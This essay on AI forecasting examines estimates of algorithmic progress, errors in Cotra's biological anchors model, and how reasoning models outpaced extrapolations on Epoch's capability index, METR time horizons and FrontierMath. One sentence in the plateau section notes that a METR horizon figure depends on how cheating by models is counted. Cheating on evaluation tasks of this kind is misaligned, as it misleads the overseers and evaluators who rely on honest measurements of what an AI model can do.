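Pooled records can expose an error that every company shares, but only after several model generations, and an error in a growth rate compounds in the meantime. Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and it grows by a factor of 10.7. After one year the leading models have about three times the effective compute she expected, and after five years about 230 times. These rates come from a comparison of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI with later data. Much of the gap comes from her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of effective compute that is hardest to measure.

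### Measuring progress in algorithms

Analysts can estimate physical compute from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from results. They usually fix a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. The compute needed had therefore halved roughly every 16 months, which means algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

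The measured amount of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. An old program might need ten times the compute of a new one to reach 80% accuracy, but a million times the compute of the new one to reach 90%. A researcher who measured at 80% would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, while one who measured at 90% would attribute almost all the progress to algorithms.

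Researchers can avoid choosing a single threshold by fitting a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took Hoffmann's formula for a language model's loss and replaced the parameters N and training tokens D with effective values that grow each year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g + h) a year even if developers never train a larger model. The formula, fitted to language models from 2012 to 2023, implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

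Newer models have usually had more compute as well as better methods, so the data can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it.

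### Why do the estimates run from 1 to 60 times a year?

Some estimates of the rate agree well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. But the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who may well have known the published figure when he made it.

A different method gives a higher and much less certain number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability and related it to training compute F:

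capability = k log F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and k for how much capability rises with compute. Estimating k required families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

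Small differences in k have large effects because it is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate of a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms, and each unit of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. After allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

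The highest estimates are for a different rate, how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to about 60 each year. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The lower figure is the median across the scores, and the higher is a weighted average. Neither is very reliable, because the factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. The researcher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

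Catching up is easier than leading because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one and already know that the level is attainable. In the comments on the full post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind added that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up. He also made a forecast that others can score. In September 2025 a DeepSeek model had reached about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Shah predicted that a year later about 3 × 10^23 would be enough for a score of 65, roughly a thirteenfold reduction, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

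The right rate depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Suppose a model was trained with 10^26 operations. At the catch-up rates of 16 and 60 times a year, other developers could match it with less than 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, after about ten months at the lower rate and seven at the higher. At 3 times a year, it would take more than two years. A regulator worried about the spread of an existing ability therefore needs the catch-up rate. But using that rate to forecast the next leading model would overestimate progress, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

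### Gains that grow with compute

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without important innovations. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. At small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer with all the tested improvements. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding generous estimates for changes they did not test, they got a total gain below 100, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a gain of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

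The missing gains seem to appear at larger scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training on more data for a given model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended in 2022, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to a factor of 3,360, with those two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Over 11 years, that is a gain of 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.5 for a total gain of 22,000.

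If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm the analyst compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine that developers train a series of transformers with ever more compute, all using one further improvement that doubles efficiency at any scale. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2.

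The link between algorithmic progress and compute matters most if growth in compute slows. Suppose physical compute has been growing 3.6 times a year and algorithms have been improving threefold a year, and then growth in compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.9 times a year. A forecaster who treats the two as independent expects effective compute to grow 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 times a year. If 88% of the algorithmic gain slows in the same proportion as compute, effective compute grows only 3.5 times a year. The gap between these figures is a rough upper limit on the effect, since part of the transformer's advantage came from inventing it and not from scaling it up.

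The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference between the scaling curves by 25% either way, and the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. They could not rule out that better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the difference.

### The biological anchors forecast

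In her forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which later commentators mostly treat as AGI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had taken a similar approach. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted AGI for 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level system rather than how much the brain uses at any moment.

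She could only guess at the answer, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and took an average weighted by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the system would have to learn. Another counted all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow from its level in 2020, when GPT-3 used about 10^23 operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

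If growth is constant, the waiting time is easy to calculate:

years = R / log₁₀(annual growth in effective compute)

R is the number of tenfold steps between the compute available and the compute required. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts R at about twelve. He compares Cotra's growth rates with those that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data in 2025, when Crox re-examined Tom Davidson's later version of her model. By his account, Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year and that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold in physical compute. The later data gave 3.0 for algorithms and, coincidentally, 3.6 for physical compute alone.

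| Rates used | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years for twelve tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

On these figures, the low estimate for algorithms added about eight and a half years by itself. Cotra would have had to overstate the compute requirement by a factor of about 50,000 to cause the same delay through the anchors. The dates in her report don't follow directly from the table, because her model allowed growth to slow in later years. At a constant 3.6 times a year, twelve tenfold steps from 2020 would end around 2042, ten years before her median.

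In the passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress for this estimate and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. She also used a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI, and because transformative AI might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

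Her final figure of 1.3 times a year corresponds to a halving time of about 2.6 years. If she had kept the 1.7 from image classifiers, the twelve steps would have taken about 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about three and a half of the extra years, and the other five come from the difference between Hernandez and Brown's result and the later estimate for language models. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the leading models of the 2020s were attempting hard ones.

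### Do Crox's own figures support the comparison?

Crox's original figures differ from Alexander's and make the errors in algorithmic progress and physical compute about equally serious. According to Crox, Davidson's model had effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 12 times. At those rates, the twelve steps take about 30 years and 11 years respectively. With algorithms improving 1.3 times a year, an overall rate of 2.5 leaves only 1.9 for physical compute, which actually grew at least fourfold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts the 30 years to 16, and correcting only the physical rate cuts it to 17.

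Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But in Crox's calculation, the faster growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. He reached about 2030 by also lowering the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He acknowledged that this judgement was hard to support with data. The wrong growth rates therefore explain only about half of the ten-year difference.

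The corrected rate is uncertain too. Analysts can more or less observe the growth of physical compute, but the threefold gain from algorithms is a disputed estimate. If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, the twelve steps take about 14 years with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 2.1-fold yearly gain from algorithms, and 9 years with the benchmark study's central estimate of 6. Across that study's full range of 1 to 50, the time falls from 22 years to 5. At the low end of the range, effective compute would have grown at the same rate that Alexander attributes to Cotra.

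### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander thinks Cotra built a sound model but got one important number wrong. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, even though few people at the time expected companies to build such large data centres. Her assumption that progress would follow effective compute has also mostly held. He reports that the strange anchors made little difference, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel. The estimates barely change when using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days.

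But so far only the model's inputs have a track record, because nobody can yet score its main result, the forecast of when AGI will arrive. Alexander judges that forecast against current expert opinion, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If AGI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will look excellent, and the corrected version will look far too early.

Critics of the method think that it has too many adjustable parts for a plausible answer to mean much. Suppose an analyst can defend any requirement from 8 to 16 tenfold steps above the level of 2020, and any growth rate from 2.5 to 10.7 times a year. She can then get any date from 2028 to 2060. The blogger nostalgebraist made a related point before the error came to light. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs that were little better than guesses. He was mainly concerned with Moore's Law, but he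 also mentioned that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. For some critics, the cancelling anchors are also a bad sign, because a procedure that produces absurd estimates at both ends may not deserve trust in the middle. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection was different, that new paradigms would overtake the whole calculation.)

In the model's favour, each of its inputs can be checked separately. Anyone could compare Cotra's assumed growth in spending, prices and efficiency with new data every year, long before the final date, and Crox found the errors this way. An expert who says only "2052" gives others no assumptions to check. The model's flexibility is a good reason to ignore the precise date, but it doesn't make the model untestable.

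A more personal criticism, from a commenter at Astral Codex Ten, is that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. He attributed this to the motivated reasoning that affects most people, not to dishonesty. As evidence, he pointed out that she later moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as general opinion, and attributed the change mostly to thinking and conversation instead of events. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made the broader charge that Open Philanthropy had reached its views on AI timelines by invalid reasoning and that those views had controlled funding.

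A defender replied in the comments that Cotra had little freedom to choose the rate, since she found only one suitable study, and that the date would have been far too late even if she had adjusted the study's figure upwards. The arithmetic supports the second point. If she had raised 1.7 by the same proportion as she lowered it, she would have got about 2.2, and the twelve steps would have taken 15 years instead of 22. The direction of her adjustment could therefore have changed the result by about six years, but the rate would still have been below the later estimate of 3.0.

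The first commenter answered that the forecaster's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date by adjusting other parts of the model, but this doesn't show that social pressure kept her from doing so. Her update also came before ChatGPT, when general opinion had moved much less. The commenter admitted that his hypothesis was hard to disprove. Forecasters can guard against the suspicion of social pressure by fixing their inputs and the reasons for them before they calculate a date, or by having different people estimate each input without seeing the result.

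### What a distribution over the rate would have changed

Alexander reports that Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, instead of distributions that change over time. Cotra did use a distribution for the compute requirement, but an error in the rate of algorithmic progress accumulates each year, like the error in the estimated drift in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

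A distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough. Suppose Cotra had treated the older study's halving times of 13 to 36 months as an 80% interval, with the logarithm of the halving time normally distributed. A threefold annual gain means a halving time of 7.6 months, and the probability of progress at least that fast would have been about 0.4%. But the evidence came from other fields, so she had reason to doubt that it applied to transformative AI. If that doubt had led her to double the interval's width on the logarithmic scale, the probability would have risen to about 9%.

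Even 9% would have made early dates noticeably more likely. By 2031 effective compute would have grown by about six orders of magnitude at her assumed rate, and by about ten with the later figure for algorithms. With the later figure, any anchor between six and ten orders of magnitude above the 2020 level would have been reached before 2031 instead of after it. She could also have used a wide distribution to decide which input to study next, by moving each input from the low end of its range to the high end and comparing the resulting dates. The rate of algorithmic progress would have stood out as both influential and poorly researched.

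Later models have adopted this approach. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from progress in computer vision, with a central rate of 0.4 tenfold steps a year (a factor of 2.5) and an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. It then multiplies the rate by a second uncertain number, because transformative models may improve faster or more slowly than vision models. With physical compute growing by a factor of 2.8 a year, twelve tenfold steps would take between about 10 and 17 years over the first interval alone.

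A model that samples growth in compute and growth in efficiency independently can give too narrow a range of dates. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a shortage of chips or money would slow both at once. Suppose each growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.21 if they are independent and 0.27 if their correlation is 0.6. The wider spread makes very early and very late dates more likely.

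## What did reasoning models do to earlier extrapolations?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A year later, the best models were well ahead of what extrapolating from earlier results would have predicted. Several groups have measured AI progress across this change, which makes it the best-documented recent case of a new method making existing forecasts wrong. They mostly agree that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, but they disagree about when this began, how large the change was and whether it can last.

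The reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model then does more computation than older models when it answers. If it writes 20,000 tokens of working where an older model wrote 500, it uses roughly 40 times as much computation, none of which counts as training compute.

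A trend fitted to training compute alone misses most of the gain from reasoning training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 model further. Estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that this raised total training compute by only about 18%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. Ho and colleagues, whose 38-benchmark measure is the basis of the index, estimated how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. By their estimate, 18% more compute should have added only about 0.7 points.

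### How much faster did progress become?

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the index's record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%, and its 90% interval for the new pace is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favour the bent line over a single straight one, by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. This is good evidence of an acceleration, but it comes from only 17 record-setting models.

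A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), backtested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The researchers added one observation at a time and judged each curve mainly on its predictions for the next six months. On three measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning models and the rest did best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the analysis can't establish a precise growth rate.

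The fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasised in recent training. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

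METR's time horizons give a similar picture, but the doubling time depends heavily on the period. The table combines METR's original estimate, two from its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026, and one that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
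| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, METR's 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7-fold |

The 89-day doubling time probably overstates the long-run pace. On METR's first set of tasks, the time horizon rose only from 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. A trend line that starts in 2024 is steeper because it starts at the end of this slow year. METR's March 2026 correction has a much smaller effect. It lowered recent values by up to 20%, and a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time measured over two years by only about 4%.

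The most abrupt change was on FrontierMath. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. That was a 15-fold rise in the odds of solving a problem. During 2025 the odds only about doubled, as the best score rose to 40.7%. Some of the jump came from the way the scores were produced. The 2% was from a single preliminary trial, while Binksmith and colleagues describe the 24% as their best guess at what o3 scored for a reasonable cost. On Epoch AI's own tests o3 reached at most 18.7%, which would make the jump 11-fold and the later rise threefold. A smooth curve through the earlier scores would have missed a jump of either size.

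### How far off was a line drawn in September 2024?

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in record-setting models from the start of September 2024 and concluded that this would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date, just before reasoning models appeared, to be as unfavourable as possible to the extrapolation.

"Slightly" seems to understate the gap in Epoch AI's published scores. A straight line through the nine record-setting models from December 2021 to May 2024 reaches about 140 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. At that line's slope of 8.3 points a year, GPT-5 arrived about 14 months early. A line through only the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches only 131. A forecaster could have defended either choice at the time, yet the two forecasts differ by almost as much as the better one missed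 by.

### Why does the acceleration start before o1?

Epoch AI's best estimate is that the acceleration began on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. The 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before their release, which is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration.

Part of the explanation is that the two lines in the fit have to meet, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump and has to begin the faster slope earlier. In newer data, which run to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted reasoning models and other models separately and found that the record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. If the lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, when no reasoning model existed. A jump in September can therefore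 look like a bend several months earlier.

One misdated score may have contributed. The dataset behind the April estimate lists only one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a record score of 132.3 in May 2024. The newer dataset lists two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The older dataset therefore probably shows progress in May that didn't come until September.

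But models without reasoning training also began improving faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year. The time horizon shows the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, about three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo two months earlier. Its October version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. GPT-4 may have been unusually advanced for its date, which would make the following year look slow, but some of the acceleration probably came from improvements unrelated to o1.

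Epoch AI treats "reasoning" as an imprecise label because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time within the same few months. The separate trend lines can't isolate the causes either, since the later analysis counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Forecasters therefore can't rely only on announcements of new methods. Anyone who waited for o1 before doubting the old trend would have ignored several months of faster progress.

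### How soon could anyone have noticed?

Single benchmarks are a poor way to detect an acceleration, because a score can shoot up simply when a benchmark reaches the range where models begin to succeed. Ho and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly the score rises as capability passes that difficulty. As before, σ is the S-shaped function. A model scores 50% when C equals D. After estimating C for each model, the researchers fit two connected lines to the record values over time and report an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by a chosen factor.

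They tested the method on synthetic data in which they knew when progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulations where the pace never changed. Suppose the method catches every real acceleration, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed. After an alarm, that chance rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

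On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for raising an alarm was 2, so a forecaster who took it literally would have missed the largest recent change in the trend, even though the estimate fell short of the threshold by much less than its uncertainty.

The index suggests how this might have looked at the time. In mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record among non-reasoning models ran from about 127 to 138. The better of the two new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, near the top of the interval but inside it. The full version of o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, when the top of the interval was about 139. The first clear sign came three months after the new method. This slightly overstates how clear the sign was at the time, because the interval uses models released up to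 February 2025, and a single result should land above a 90% interval by chance about once in 20 tries.

### Forecasts before and after o3

AI Digest's survey about 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so Binksmith and colleagues could compare people who responded before the announcement with those who responded after it. Before the announcement, the median respondent predicted a FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 that o3 had beaten by the end of 2024. Later respondents predicted much higher scores.

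The survey's final median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it is weak evidence of how well people could foresee the jump, because many of them answered after it had happened. At least half of the earlier respondents had predicted less than 24%, so for the overall median to be 40%, the median of the later respondents must have been at least 40%. The accurate median therefore combined forecasts from one group that was far too low and another that was about right or too high.

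Forecasts for RE-Bench also rose after the announcement, although the starting value that respondents saw had barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61. Respondents seem to have concluded that AI was improving faster in general, not just in mathematics. That was a reasonable inference, and the final result of 1.13 supports it. However, different people answered in December and January, so part of the rise could reflect who was answering.

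The effect of o3 on forecasts was less clear for software problems. The survey initially showed respondents a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers updated it to o3's 71.7% only several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some people who predicted slow progress had reasoned from the older figure. Even so, the median forecast was too high, so knowing about o3 did not make every forecast more accurate.

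Prediction markets had a different problem, which was that progress could exceed what their question writers had planned for. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* divided low scores into narrow ranges but put everything from 30% to 100% in one. By January 2025 traders gave that top range an 89% chance, and the page directed them to a new market with more suitable ranges. The traders were right, but the old market had lost most of its value as a forecast, because someone who expected 35% and someone who expected 95% would bet on the same range.

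### Two S-curves instead of an exponential

Faster growth after a new method may not last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They used the 15 models that were among the best when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

Their simplest alternative is a single S-curve for the time horizon, which looks exponential at first but levels off at twice the height of its midpoint. They estimated that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had found that it would be far in the future.

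Their second model separates what the base model can do from what reasoning training adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts multiply because such training is of little use on a weak model. In this account, improvement in base models was slowing by late 2024 (the base curve's midpoint was 21 November), and gains from reasoning took over before the slowdown became visible. The reasoning curve would reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

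Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error. The table gives the square roots, which are typical errors in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts for more than a 100% error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and all the errors are for the models used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe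 their work as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

### What happened to the plateau?

The single curve should level off at roughly twice its height at the midpoint, which falls in early June 2025. METR had measured time horizons of 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at its midpoint and should level off at about 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes.

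Claude Opus 4.5 had arguably passed that level before the paper appeared. Anthropic released it five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, though the 95% interval, from 109 to 1,225 minutes, included the plateau. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, nearly five times the plateau. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised its estimates only from 137 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, so it can't account for a fivefold gap.

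The two-part model levels off later. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, it would have been about five and a half hours by then. Mythos Preview had roughly three times that horizon several months earlier, so both the two-part model and the exponential it was meant to challenge were too low. Even the lowest of METR's three June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is about twice the forecast. That figure is below the one for Mythos Preview, but it depends too much on how METR counts cheating to be evidence of a slowdown.

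These results refute the fitted plateaus, but the idea behind them could still be right. The height of an S-curve is very hard to estimate until growth has clearly slowed, so someone could refit the same model to the new data and get a higher, later plateau. The more durable part of the argument is that a long exponential trend can be made up of gains from successive methods, each of which speeds up and then levels off. If each new method eventually multiplied the horizon by eight and another arrived every two years, the horizon would double every eight months on average. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming that further methods will arrive on time. Ge and colleagues say the data can't show whether they will.

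The index provides a small recent check on the trend for reasoning models. The latest record in Epoch AI's September data was Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, set in June 2026. No model listed up to mid-August beat it, and by then the trend had reached 164.5. The record was about seven weeks behind the trend, a gap that is common between major releases and far too short to count as a plateau.

### A break or a bend?

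A forecaster could describe the same data as a trend break in 2024 or as a modest bend in growth that had been fast for years. If it was a break, the forecaster should rely mostly on the newer models, but if it was only a bend, the longer record is still useful and the latest pace may partly be luck.

Time horizons on METR's newer tasks allow a rough comparison. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. The table projects that horizon eight months ahead, to April 2026, at each doubling time. It also shows how long it would take at each rate to go from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

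| Doubling time | Forecast for April 2026 | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 hours | 24 months |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 14 months |
| 89 days | 24 hours | 10 months |

The measurement of at least 16 hours counts against the seven-month trend. It fits either of the faster trends, because a four-month doubling time predicts almost 16 hours and METR's tasks are too short to distinguish 16 hours from 24. "Break" is therefore the better description for forecasts about a year ahead in mathematics and programming. The old doubling time and the FrontierMath forecasts from before o3 both underestimated progress. Forecasts based on training compute would have missed most of the gain from R1. Pimpale and colleagues' formula, based mostly on older models, had mixed results.

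Forecasts with wide ranges remain plausible under either description. The seven-month trend was too low by about one doubling over those eight months. That is within the range from the earlier example, where Farmer and Lafond's formula gave one and a half doublings either way for a single step. METR originally predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. That also remains plausible, because faster progress would only make it happen sooner.

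The evidence for a break is weakest outside mathematics and programming. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line still predicted best, and none of these measures covers laboratory biology or persuasion. A developer forecasting those abilities has no good reason to adopt the 89-day doubling time, but can't safely assume the old pace either. If a safeguard for month-long tasks takes a year to build, it would be ready a year early under the slowest trend in the table and two months late under the fastest.

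## How can a forecast allow for advances nobody has yet made?

Nobody can list the methods researchers will discover next year, but a forecaster can estimate how often new methods have broken trends in the past and allow for a similar chance that one will break the trend she is projecting. Her estimate depends heavily on which history she uses.

### How often does technology jump?

The largest count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020. The researchers collected records for 38 measures of technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the length of bridges, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. A new record of 800 adds 200, which is 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early. They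 called a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

AI Impacts (2019) found 88 discontinuities, 14 of them both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. On average, a measure had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. That rate is a loose upper limit, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had discontinuities. They acknowledge that they followed no formal procedure for choosing them.

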